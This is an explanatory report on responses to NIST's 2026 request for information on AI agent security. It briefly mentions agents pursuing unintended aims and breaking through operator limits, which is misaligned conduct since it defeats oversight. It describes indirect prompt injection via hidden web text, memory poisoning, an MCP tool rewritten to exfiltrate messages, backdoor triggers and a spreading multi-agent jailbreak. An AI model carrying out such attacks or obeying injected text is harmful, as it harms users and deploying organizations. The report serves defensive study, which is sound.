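# Public responses to NIST's 2026 request for information on AI agent security

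## What NIST asked and who answered

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents. It used a request for information, a notice that asks for facts and advice but creates no rules. More than 930 organizations and individuals had answered by the March 9 deadline. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, banks, defense contractors, university laboratories and very small projects. Each answer is a filing in the public docket NIST-2025-0035.

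An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Suppose a woman wants to move her dentist appointment to next week. A chatbot can draft the email for her, but an agent can find a free afternoon in her calendar, write to the dental practice, read the reply and change the calendar entry.

A language model on its own only produces text, so other software, called the harness, carries out the actions. The harness passes the woman's request to the model along with a list of tools the model may use. The model writes a tool call, such as a search of next week's calendar. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next call, and the loop continues until the task is done.

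Two older ideas from computer security apply when the harness carries out a call. Least privilege means giving a program or person only the access the task requires. The appointment agent needs the calendar and a way to write to one address, but not the woman's bank password. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach, so that any damage from a bad command stays inside it.

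### The agency and its powers

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes measurement methods, standards and technical guidelines. It is not a regulator, as Cybersecurity Dive noted in its report on the comments, and it cannot order companies to secure their systems. The request came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small NIST unit that tests AI models for weaknesses and, according to CIO Dive, works with industry on voluntary security standards. In its announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST promised only that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's research.

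Companies still had reason to respond. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the docket for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, they expect any standard NIST publishes to gain force in other ways. Courts may treat it as the measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers may require it.

### The request

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* appeared in the Federal Register on January 8, 2026. In it, NIST defined an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" (the harness) that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them.

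NIST limited the request to agents that can change "external state", meaning lasting changes outside the agent system itself. Moving a dentist appointment, for example, would count. Chatbots and systems that only look up documents before answering were out of scope unless they bear directly on the security of agents. NIST wanted comments on how agents can be attacked or go wrong, not on people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks.

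Ordinary software bugs affect agents too, but NIST put them aside and asked about risks that come from having a machine learning model inside the system. It named three sources:

- **Hostile data.** An attacker may hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads while working (indirect prompt injection), or may corrupt the data from which a developer trains the model (data poisoning).
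- **Insecure models.** Somebody may have deliberately built a backdoor into the model, a hidden behavior that a chosen signal sets off.
- **Models that do harm unprompted.** A model that nobody has tampered with may satisfy the letter of its instructions in a way its developer never wanted, which researchers call specification gaming, or may pursue aims that its developer or user did not intend, which they call misalignment.

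The first two sources overlap. NIST counted data poisoning as hostile data in the notice, and as a way a model becomes insecure in its announcement four days later. The third source matters more for what follows, because much of computer security is defense against an adversary and here there is none. NIST included such behavior when it threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data, which security engineers traditionally protect. A group of university researchers took up this third source in Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, partly because they expected most other commenters to concentrate elsewhere.

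The request contains 24 lettered questions in five groups. For people with little time, NIST marked nine of them as priorities.

| Group | Subject | Priority questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | What is new about threats to agents, how they vary and change, whether they hold back adoption, what happens when several agents interact | 1(a) threats unique to agents; 1(d) how threats have changed and may develop |
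| 2. Security practices | Controls in the model, in the system around it and through human oversight; updates; existing guidelines | 2(a) which controls work and how mature they are; 2(e) which existing guidelines apply |
| 3. Assessment | Finding weaknesses during development and incidents afterwards; what model developers should document | 3(a) methods; 3(b) how to assess a particular system |
| 4. Deployment environments | Limiting what an agent can reach, undoing its actions, dealing with outsiders, monitoring | 4(a) limits on access; 4(b) changes to the environment, including rollback; 4(d) monitoring |
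| 5. Other considerations | Useful tools, the role of government, research needs, other countries, lessons from other fields | None |

Commenters could skip questions, and many did, so a company's silence on a point is poor evidence of what it thinks. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that Intel addressed only the fifth group of questions and Google mainly the first two, while Twilio, Autodesk and the accounting firm PwC addressed them all.

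In February 2026, while the comment period was still open, NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a wider program to promote industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, along with research on agent security and identity. The request's questions do not mention the initiative, but the answers are directly relevant to its security research.

### The docket

Published counts of the responses differ by a factor of more than ten. Cybersecurity Dive took its figure of more than 930 from the docket just after the deadline. Wallsten and Oh Lam, writing in June, counted "over 80 substantive comments". Their review links to 72 separate filings, two of them from the security company CrowdStrike.

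The larger number counts submissions of every kind and length, while the smaller one counts those that two readers selected as substantive. The readers give no test for what makes a comment substantive, and their selection leaves out some serious ones. Two examples are CNAS (2026), in which the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, discusses how far an organization can trust an agent's judgment, and *NIST RFI Response* from the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced AI. The counts support little more than the claim that NIST received more than 930 submissions, of which at least several dozen are detailed.

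The highest docket number among the 72 is 0535, well short of 930. The most likely explanation is that the government's comment website counts all submissions received, but agencies can leave out duplicates and irrelevant submissions when they post. NIST had committed to posting all *relevant* comments that arrived on time.

The filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam list give a fair idea of who wrote at length, but not of the whole docket. They include AI developers and large cloud companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Perplexity, Hugging Face and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Security, identity and network firms are another large group, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta, Cisco and Cloudflare. Eleven filings come from trade associations, including BSA for business software, TechNet for the broader technology industry and a joint filing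 by the main banking groups. Companies that build agents into their own products or operations, such as JPMorgan Chase, Salesforce, Docusign and Intuit, also filed, as did defense contractors and consultancies. Other filings came from researchers at Princeton, MIT, Johns Hopkins and Wharton, and from think tanks with varied political leanings. Few government bodies are on the list, and the California Privacy Protection Agency is the only US regulator.

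The commenters chose to respond, mostly because they build, sell, study or worry about agents, so a statement such as "most filings recommend X" describes only the people who wrote in. Companies often recommend something close to what they sell. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposes a naming service for agents anchored in domain names. Even the smallest filers do this. The Box Commons, a group building credentials for AI agent safety, called NIST's framing "dangerously incomplete" in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) and asked NIST to recognize behavioral safety as a separate security domain. The advice may still be right, since a firm that sells a control usually knows a good deal about it, but ten vendors agreeing on the need for their kind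 of product is weaker evidence than ten independent findings.

The docket may also lack evidence that companies hold privately. NIST said it would post comments without redaction and warned commenters to leave out confidential business information, which gave companies a reason to withhold unpublished records of attacks on their agents.

The filings show the range of arguments, how particular companies say they build their defenses, and what they will commit to in public. Filers are most credible when they admit something against their own interest. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, argues that a model's own defenses need at least one enforced limit outside the model. Its members have no commercial reason to advertise that weakness.

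### NIST's own summary

In May 2026, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) as NIST AI 800-5. It gives an overview of comments on threats, ways to reduce and assess them, and how government could help. One of its five authors, Peter Cihon, is the CAISI adviser NIST had named as the contact for the request, so the summary comes at least partly from the people who framed the questions.

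Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worries about security are holding back adoption. They agreed just as widely that cybersecurity fundamentals still apply but need adapting to deal with agents adequately. They saw a role for government in giving guidance on implementation, helping organizations share information and promoting standards.

The finding about adoption needs the most caution. NIST wrote in the request that these risks may "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations", and asked in question 1(c) how far they were doing so. Firms that had deployed agents without worrying about security had little reason to reply, and there seem to be many of them. When the request came out, CIO Dive reported that many companies had adopted agents without fully understanding their flaws or planning for them. Security worries may well slow down careful buyers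 such as banks, but the responses cannot show how much adoption those worries prevent overall.

The finding about existing practice is better supported as an account of what commenters think, because Wallsten and Oh Lam read the filings separately and concluded that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks.

Four NIST documents come up again and again in that connection:

- The **AI Risk Management Framework** (2023) is a general guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.
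- **SP 800-53** is NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls for information systems, from which an organization picks the ones it needs.
- **SP 800-61**, revised in April 2025, gives recommendations for responding to cybersecurity incidents.
- **SP 800-218A** (July 2024) sets out secure development practices for generative AI.

NIST cited three of these in the request, but not SP 800-61. Commenters brought that one up, including Anthropic and Microsoft, who argue that its concept of an incident does not fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm.

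### What became of CAISI

The center that issued the request now has its third name. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration turned it into CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce described that overhaul as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents.

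NIST complied quickly. It last modified its AI topic page, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, and its October 2026 documents use CAISI's new name, which also heads the center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The duties listed there are much the same as in January and still include security guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers and tests of models. Other agencies have been slower. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some still writing "AI" in December.

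Leadership turnover and a small budget may limit the center's ability to act on the 930 comments. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center in the meantime. Raman was still doing both jobs in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress asked why in August.

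In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that center staff had recently received instructions to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this change could let political appointees soften or suppress the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

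## The threats commenters described

Most of the threats in the docket follow from one of the ways agents differ from chatbots. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, CNAS, 2026) sets out these differences. A person reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens in the world, whereas an agent may act many times before a person looks. An agent also takes in text that no person gave it, such as search results and program output. It may keep notes that outlast the conversation, and its output may become another agent's input.

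Boston Consulting Group made much the same point. In Wallsten and Oh Lam's paraphrase, it told NIST that security used to depend on what a model can write and now depends on what the system may do.

### Indirect prompt injection

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that commenters generally agreed indirect prompt injection is the top threat. They say Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the search company Elastic share the Frontier Model Forum's view that a model's own resistance to it is not enough.

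The attack works because the harness combines the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of a web page into one text input for the language model. The model cannot reliably distinguish the text it should obey from the text it should only read, so anyone who can write on the page can try to give the agent orders.

Hayum and colleagues mention a purchasing agent that a malicious web page leads to accept grossly inflated prices. Suppose an office manager gives such an agent a company card and asks it to buy a printer cartridge from the cheapest of several shops. The attack could then go like this:

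1. The agent opens the page of a shop whose owner has added a line in white letters on a white background. The line states that this shop is the buyer's approved supplier and that prices elsewhere no longer matter.
2. The harness copies the text of the page, including the hidden line, into the model's input.
3. The model should now write a tool call that opens the next shop's page. If the injection works, it writes an order for a $60 cartridge at $400.
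4. The harness checks whether the agent may place orders. It may, so the harness sends the order.

The manager gets a receipt for something she asked for. Nobody stole a password, and every program did what its developer built it to do. A chatbot that read the same page might have recommended the wrong shop, but the manager would have seen the price before paying. Anthropic (2026) drew a similar distinction in its filing between a manipulated chatbot, which gives a bad answer, and a manipulated agent, which takes a bad action. It added that each new tool gives attackers another way in, and that a task with many steps gives them many chances to attack.

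Developers also cannot fix the weakness as they would an ordinary bug, by finding the faulty lines of code, changing them and testing the result. Hayum and colleagues point out that a model's behavior comes from billions of parameters, with no such lines to inspect. Even after retraining, a developer can hardly confirm that the weakness is gone in every context. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models".

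The Future of Life Institute (2026) went further and told NIST that indirect prompt injection has no analog in conventional security. That claim is too strong, because SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites, also makes a system treat data as commands. The attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no such separate channel, so indirect prompt injection lacks a dependable cure.

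### Corrupted memory

The office manager's agent may overpay more than once. If it saves a note that the shop is the approved supplier, it will send next month's order there too, even if the owner has deleted the hidden line by then.

Many agents write such notes as a normal part of their work. According to Anthropic, they record preferences, summarize documents and note approaches that worked. An attacker only has to put misleading content where the agent will process it, and the agent saves it itself. A chatbot without stored memory loses the false information when the conversation ends. The attack is hard to catch because a filter may have scanned the shop's page and passed it weeks before the order, and the order looks like normal reasoning from the agent's own records.

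M3AAWG, an industry group that fights spam and other abuse of messaging systems, asked NIST to treat this "runtime" poisoning as a growing risk alongside the poisoning of training data. It listed three targets:

- the agent's long-term memory;
- the databases from which software retrieves documents to add to the model's input;
- the context window, which is the text the model is working with at the moment.

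False text can do damage for as long as it is stored. Text in the context window disappears when the task ends, unless the agent saves it somewhere. A false document in a shared database can mislead every agent that retrieves it. Hayum and colleagues warn that a compromise can last indefinitely if storage carries over from one run of an agent to the next.

An agent can also corrupt its memory without an attacker. Anthropic describes agents that save a mistaken inference or an outdated fact and treat it as settled from then on. The office agent might buy one cartridge for a borrowed printer, record that model as the office's own and order the wrong cartridge for months. A filter for hostile text would not catch the error. Commenters disagree on whether this kind of harm is a security matter.

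*We Told NIST How to Secure AI Agents* describes a small developer's system that merges an agent's overlapping memories into fewer, sharper ones. A false memory that survives the merging becomes more trusted. The developer also knows of no way to check whether a memory is poisoned when the agent writes it, and calls this the most serious unaddressed threat in its design. The developer gives no measurements, and other systems may work differently, but its account is more believable because it describes a flaw in its own product.

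### Tools that change after approval

According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry groups told NIST that agents are especially risky because they can connect to outside databases and physical equipment through systems such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard, originally from Anthropic, that gives models a common way to find and use tools. The model reads each tool's plain-language description to work out what the tool does and when to call it.

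A malicious tool can run harmful code, like any bad software, but it can also carry out prompt injection by putting text straight into the model's input. Anthropic argues that conventional guidance on software supply chains covers only the code.

The risk is greatest for tools that run on somebody else's servers, because the operator can offer a harmless tool and then change what it does after users approve it. Users can inspect a tool installed on their own machine and keep using the same version. Anthropic says the main defense today is curation, in which a trusted party reviews tools before users connect to them. But curation alone cannot protect users from an operator who changes a tool after the review.

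*Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts how the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in April 2025. Its researchers built a tool that supposedly supplied a random fact of the day and connected it to an agent that also had a legitimate WhatsApp tool. The fact tool later changed its own description to include instructions about WhatsApp. The agent then used the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, to send the user's message history to a number the attacker controlled. Asking the user to approve each tool would not have helped much, because the malicious instructions were in one tool's description and the agent carried them out with another tool.

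### Poisoned models and unsafe configuration

An attacker can also tamper with a model before deployment, for example by corrupting its training data to plant a backdoor. In a simple chatbot, someone has to type the signal that activates the backdoor, called a trigger, into the conversation. An agent collects text from many places, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that triggers may appear in its ordinary inputs. For example, an attacker could put a trigger in a product listing and wait for purchasing agents to read it.

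The Forum cites recent research in which backdoors responded to inexact versions of their triggers. An attacker therefore does not need to reproduce a trigger perfectly, but a tester is also more likely to find it by chance. The research also describes practical ways to search for backdoors in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

M3AAWG thinks developers already have useful defenses against poisoned training data but use them too rarely. Developers can check the data for statistical anomalies, draw it from several sources, and review fine-tuning data (used for further training for a particular purpose) as carefully as they review production code. A company that rents a finished model can do none of this and has to rely on the developer.

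Customers have much more control over configuration. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that deploy agents without strong authentication or extend them beyond the setting they were designed for. Such gaps can turn a small manipulation into a large breach. With a $100 limit on the office manager's card, the $400 order would have failed whatever the model wrote.

Anthropic says that a model that falls for a prompt injection inside a tight sandbox does little damage, while the same model with wide access to files and stored passwords can do a great deal. Hayum and colleagues likewise warn that two agents built on the same model can carry radically different risks. According to Anthropic, companies configure agents loosely because the market currently rewards them for shipping quickly and connecting their agents to as much as possible.

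### Two lists of the same dangers

The Frontier Model Forum and BSA each gave NIST a list of four threats, with little obvious overlap. The Forum named rogue action, sensitive data disclosure, integrity attacks and unsafe configuration. BSA's list, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive, covers the properties of agents that defeat existing controls: they act on their own, switch between tools, retain information and behave unpredictably. The table shows where each threat falls.

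| Danger | Frontier Model Forum's heading | BSA's heading |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes a harmful action | Rogue action, with prompt injection as a main cause | Autonomous behavior that needs oversight |
| An agent reveals private data | Sensitive data disclosure | No separate heading |
| An attacker corrupts what an agent retains | No separate heading | Retention of information over time |
| An attacker corrupts the model in training | Integrity attacks | No separate heading |
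| An agent moves between tools, so fixed rules fit badly | No separate heading | Switching between tools |
| A company deploys an agent with weak access controls | Unsafe configuration | No separate heading |
| The same input produces different behavior | Background to the whole list | Non-deterministic behavior |

The Forum's list mixes results, such as rogue action and data disclosure, with causes, such as integrity attacks and unsafe configuration. Prompt injection therefore comes up under several headings. BSA's list, as Cybersecurity Dive describes it, has no heading for prompt injection, although hidden instructions could exploit each of BSA's four properties.

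This makes it hard to rank threats by counting how many commenters named them, since the count depends on the headings. Wallsten and Oh Lam put indirect prompt injection first based on their own judgment after reading the filings, and they published no tally. Their judgment has some outside support. In December 2025, the security organization OWASP released a list of the top ten risks for agents, with contributions from more than 100 security researchers, and ranked the hijacking of an agent's goals first.

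### How a compromise spreads between agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents. Suppose the office now has a parent agent that manages the budget and a sub-agent that does the shopping. The sub-agent reads the poisoned page and reports that it has found the approved supplier. The parent agent sees only the report, not the page, and makes the payment.

Anthropic uses the term "trust escalation" for the way an attacker's text becomes more credible when a sub-agent repeats it, since a parent agent is likely to trust a sub-agent's report more than raw text from the web. Agents also exchange material through shared files and delegated tasks, and Anthropic knows of no established way to verify what passes between them. Programs in older networks exchange messages in fixed formats and can reject anything that does not fit, but agents write to each other in ordinary language, where a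 false statement looks much like a true one.

Permissions can also spread when one agent delegates a task to another. The system has to determine which of the first agent's permissions the second receives, and it has to do so again if the second agent calls a third. The simplest design passes on all of them, which would give the shopping agent the parent agent's full spending power and expose that power to any page the shopping agent reads. Least privilege would mean passing on only the permissions the errand needs, but somebody has to work out what those are for each errand. Anthropic describes this problem as unsolved and says companies in regulated industries are asking for answers.

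It is also hard for an agent to know what it is interacting with. Hayum and colleagues give the example of Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which protects messages in transit between agents but does not reveal which model the other agent runs or how its harness works. A message can therefore arrive unaltered from an agent that an attacker has already hijacked.

For the extreme case, Hayum and colleagues cite "Agent Smith", a simulation by Gu and colleagues of up to a million agents that could store images in memory and share them. The researchers placed one jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, in the memory of a single agent. The jailbreak was a specially altered image, which the agents passed on as they talked in random pairs each round. According to Hayum and colleagues, 27 to 31 rounds were enough to jailbreak the entire network.

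That is close to the fastest possible spread. Each agent meets only one partner per round, so the number of jailbroken agents can at most double. Starting from one agent, doubling every round would take 20 rounds to reach a million (2^20 is about 1.05 million).

But the conditions strongly favored the attacker. Every agent ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so an image that worked on one would work on the others. Agents were paired at random, so no group stayed isolated for long, and no administrator was watching for trouble and shutting agents down. Hayum and colleagues concede that real deployments are less uniform but maintain that one compromised agent threatens every agent it can reach. The simulation supports that claim, but it is a poor guide to how fast a jailbreak would spread in practice. Real networks may still be less varied than they look, since many companies build their agents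 on the same few models.

Using several agents can improve security too. Anthropic notes that a system can give untrusted content to a separate agent, which limits how far a compromise can reach. In the office example, the shopping agent could have no payment card and return only a price and a product number. The hidden line might still fool that agent, but the parent agent would see that $400 is a lot for a cartridge.

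### Were the attacks theoretical?

Anthropic told NIST in March that developers should prepare for threats "that are largely theoretical today". It based its list of threats on its own research and testing rather than observed incidents. It thought most attackers could still make more money from phishing or ransomware than from attacking agents, but expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable things.

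Attacks through agents' tools were no longer just theoretical. *Response to NIST Request for Information*, another filing in the same docket, described a malicious MCP package called postmark-mcp, discovered by the firm Koi Security. A single line of its code secretly sent thousands of emails a day to an outsider, and the filing estimated that about 300 organizations were affected. The case shows that criminals had begun to target the software around agents, but it is weak evidence about prompt injection because ordinary code stole the emails without fooling a model.

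The same filing cites a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used the agent against other targets, so the incident doesn't show whether agents themselves were under attack.

Evidence on injection came after the filings. SmarterArticles reports that detections of indirect prompt injection by the security company Check Point rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching one percent of all the prompts it observed. If the share of prompts rose fivefold, it was about 0.2 percent in March, when Anthropic filed. Check Point also found attackers planting malicious configuration files that agents load and trust across sessions, which combines injection with corrupted memory. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals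 were developing injection tools specifically for agents.

Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and its count may have grown partly because more people were using agents or because its detectors improved. The count also covers only attempts, so it doesn't measure how often agents followed the injected instructions. Even so, attackers were clearly trying, and within months of the filing "largely theoretical" no longer described injection either. Anthropic's forecast that attacks would increase has proved more accurate than its description of the threat at the time.

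### NIST's draft taxonomy

On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, SP 2400-102, and asked for comments by December 18. The draft calls AI agents "agentic SI systems" (SI for super intelligence). It succeeds a March 2025 edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), which treated agents as one topic within attacks on generative AI. The new draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index alongside the general one, so that people can refer precisely to a particular attack.

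NIST classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Under this scheme, a poisoned shop page would be an attack on a system in use, by someone who controls one web page and may know nothing about how the model works. A backdoor would be an attack during training, by someone who can alter the data. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's list, the scheme separates what the attacker wants from how the attacker gets in.

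Five people wrote the 2026 draft, and all of them also worked on the 2025 edition. One of them, Maia Hamin, also helped write NIST's summary of the public responses. In its announcement, NIST credits a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, but does not mention the responses.

Every category starts from an attacker, so an agent that corrupts its own memory has no obvious place in the scheme. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) addressed part of that problem by introducing the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent breaks through its operator's limits without direction from the operator or an attacker. An agent that orders the wrong cartridge for months without anyone noticing, and without breaking any limit, would fit neither document.

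## What AI developers argued

Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity all advised NIST to plan for attacks that succeed in fooling the model. Anthropic wrote that no model will ever be perfectly robust to every hostile input. OpenAI had publicly taken a similar view before the request came out. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), filed by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a December 2025 CyberScoop report in which OpenAI says prompt injection may never be "solved" for browser agents like its Atlas.

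Anthropic wants companies to ask how much damage an agent could do if somebody compromised its model, as well as whether somebody could compromise it.

### Anthropic's four layers

Anthropic treats security as a property of the whole system, which it divides into the model, the tools, the harness and the execution environment, meaning the container or machine that sets the outer limits on what the agent can reach. Most security testing today focuses on the model, but Anthropic thinks the harness and the environment have more effect on the outcome of an attack. It points out that an injection that fools the model can do less harm in a tight sandbox than on a machine with wide access.

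The example of the office manager's purchasing agent shows what each layer can contribute. A hidden line on a shop's page has steered the agent toward paying $400 for a $60 cartridge.

| Layer | What it could do about the order | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Ignore the hidden line, or ask the manager before paying so much | A trick unlike those in its training |
| Tools | Refuse payments above $100 or to shops outside a list | A $95 order from a shop on the list |
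| Harness | Log every page and tool call, and run a check before payment | Anything the check does not look for |
| Execution environment | Keep the agent away from other files, passwords and websites | An overpriced order through a site the agent may use |

Of the four, only the model can judge whether an action makes sense. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, and builds its products to show the user a plan before work starts. It also wants agents to pause before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting a production database. But whether a step is serious often depends on information the model doesn't have. Anthropic's tests of whether models recognize such actions and whether monitors catch the ones they miss show "meaningful but incomplete coverage".

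Limits on tools can be fine-grained. An agent that reads email may need access to only some of it, and one that pays bills may need to pay only a few recipients. Such limits work well for an agent with a single job, but a general assistant needs wide access by design, so its security depends more on the other layers. Because the harness handles every action, it is the natural place for logs and automatic checks.

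Within the agent's environment, Anthropic pays particular attention to outgoing network connections, because stolen data has to leave through them. A company with a tight perimeter can let the agent work freely inside it, while one with a more open setup relies more on people approving individual actions.

Anthropic also writes that hard boundaries at this last layer catch whatever the other layers miss. The cartridge order suggests that this claim is too strong, because the environment has to let the agent reach shops and pay them, and the bad order uses that same access. A spending cap would stop the order only if somebody had thought of the cap beforehand and set it low enough. Boundaries work best against harm that requires access the agent doesn't need for its job, such as copying a password file. Anthropic's more modest claim, that the layers catch different failures and no single layer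 is enough, is easier to defend. It rests on reasoning about design, since the filing has no measurements of how much damage each layer prevents.

The layers don't have settled names either. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. This definition includes much of what Anthropic counts as the tool layer, although both separate the harness from the environment. Two companies using different definitions could therefore investigate the same incident and blame different layers.

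In April, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* restated the argument for a wider audience and added that the stakes for the same agent are different on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

### Amazon's security box

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, summarized the company's filing in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. It was blunter than Anthropic, describing language models as "probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms". AWS therefore argued that companies should start with deterministic controls, which are limits that ordinary code enforces outside the model, with the same result whatever the model writes.

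AWS calls this set of controls a "security box", and every exchange between the agent and the outside world has to pass through it. When the purchasing agent tries to pay, for example, a central gateway checks which agent is asking, whether it may use the payment tool, and whether details such as the amount are within the rules. Without a gateway, a company with 10 agents and 30 tools might have to manage up to 300 separate pairings. AWS also wants to keep agents from changing the logs that record their actions, just as companies don't let employees edit their own audit records.

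According to AWS, nobody can get around these controls by manipulating the model. That is true of calls the rules forbid, but an attacker can still manipulate the agent into doing something harmful that the rules allow. The protection therefore depends on how good the rules are, and AWS expects them to become too complex for people to manage well. It suggests that specialized AI agents might eventually replace some of the fixed limits. Those agents would bring back some of the unpredictability that the controls are meant to contain.

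AWS's advice fits its own products more closely than any other developer's advice fits theirs. AWS names a part of its agent platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, for nearly every element of the design, including the isolated machines, identities, gateway, policy rules and logs, so a customer could follow the advice by buying the whole system from Amazon.

AWS has formally verified key parts of the software that isolates agents, meaning it has proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. Such a proof cannot show that a customer wrote sensible rules, and AWS reports no tests of the complete isolation system against attackers.

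### Perplexity's last line of defense

Perplexity, which sells agents, also wants a deterministic layer of defense. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a lightly adapted version of the company's filing, describes a series of defenses, each meant to stop some of what the previous one misses.

Filters scan text before the model reads it. Li and colleagues warn that false alarms can far outnumber real ones, because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 99 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of harmless pages. Out of 100,000 pages, the filter will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999, so about nine alarms in ten are false. If the agent discards every flagged page, it loses a lot of good material. If it asks a person each time, the person will soon stop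 reading the warnings.

Developers also train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from a web page. Li and colleagues consider this training useful but unreliable on its own, because the model learns the ranking and nothing in its design enforces it.

The third defense restricts how the agent works. Their main example is CaMeL, a research design that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the web pages but cannot change the plan, and the software tracks which data came from outside. The hidden line on the shop's page might still produce a false price, but it could not make the agent skip the other shops. However, somebody has to define the legitimate sequences of steps in advance, and nobody yet knows how to do that fully for an assistant that accepts any request.

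The last defenses are fixed limits: lists of permitted tools, caps on how often an agent may make payments or deletions, and checks on the format of each tool call. Li and colleagues rate these as the most mature defenses, already common in working products.

In Perplexity's filing, Li and colleagues also show why a model's resistance to prompt injection is only part of the problem. A flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, let attackers take over after a single click, and the attack did not involve the model's behavior. NIST had set ordinary software bugs aside in its request, but Li and colleagues argue that anyone judging the risk of agents also has to look at the software that makes them possible. The example is convenient for Perplexity because the filing describes security incidents involving OpenClaw but none involving Perplexity's own agents, which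 the company says have millions of users.

### Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. This request is less commercially slanted than Amazon's advice, since public benchmark results can make a company's models look bad as easily as good.

Microsoft argued that NIST should extend its existing frameworks and update its definition of a security incident. Amazon also favored extending the frameworks. Both companies sell to businesses and agencies that already work with them, so extending them would let customers and suppliers reuse much of their compliance work. A startup without experience using the frameworks would gain less.

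Wallsten and Oh Lam attribute no particular recommendation to OpenAI or to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for anyone to download. They list only the questions each company answered. Both answered all nine of NIST's priority questions, and OpenAI also answered questions on systems of several agents, government collaboration and research. The lists are rough, since the one for Anthropic omits five questions that its filing answers under their own headings. They also don't show whether OpenAI would prefer NIST to focus on the model or on the software around it.

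### Who should do what

Anthropic says the developer of a model should be responsible for making it more resistant to attack. For its own model, it combines training with classifiers, which are smaller programs that check the model's input, output and internal activity for signs of an attack. It says the firm that deploys an agent should provide a sandbox, narrow permissions, monitoring and audit logs. These safeguards should increase with what the agent can do, so a coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less protection than an agent that can change live systems.

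AWS addresses nearly all its advice to the organization running the agent. It recommends that the organization retest its agents whenever the model, instructions or tools change, because any of these changes can alter an agent's behavior. This could be burdensome, since the organization doesn't control when the model's developer releases an update.

Perplexity does not distinguish between the roles of model maker and system builder, but Li and colleagues list the companies that supply models, memory services and tools among the parties that could attack an agent system. The builder therefore has to decide how far to trust the system's suppliers.

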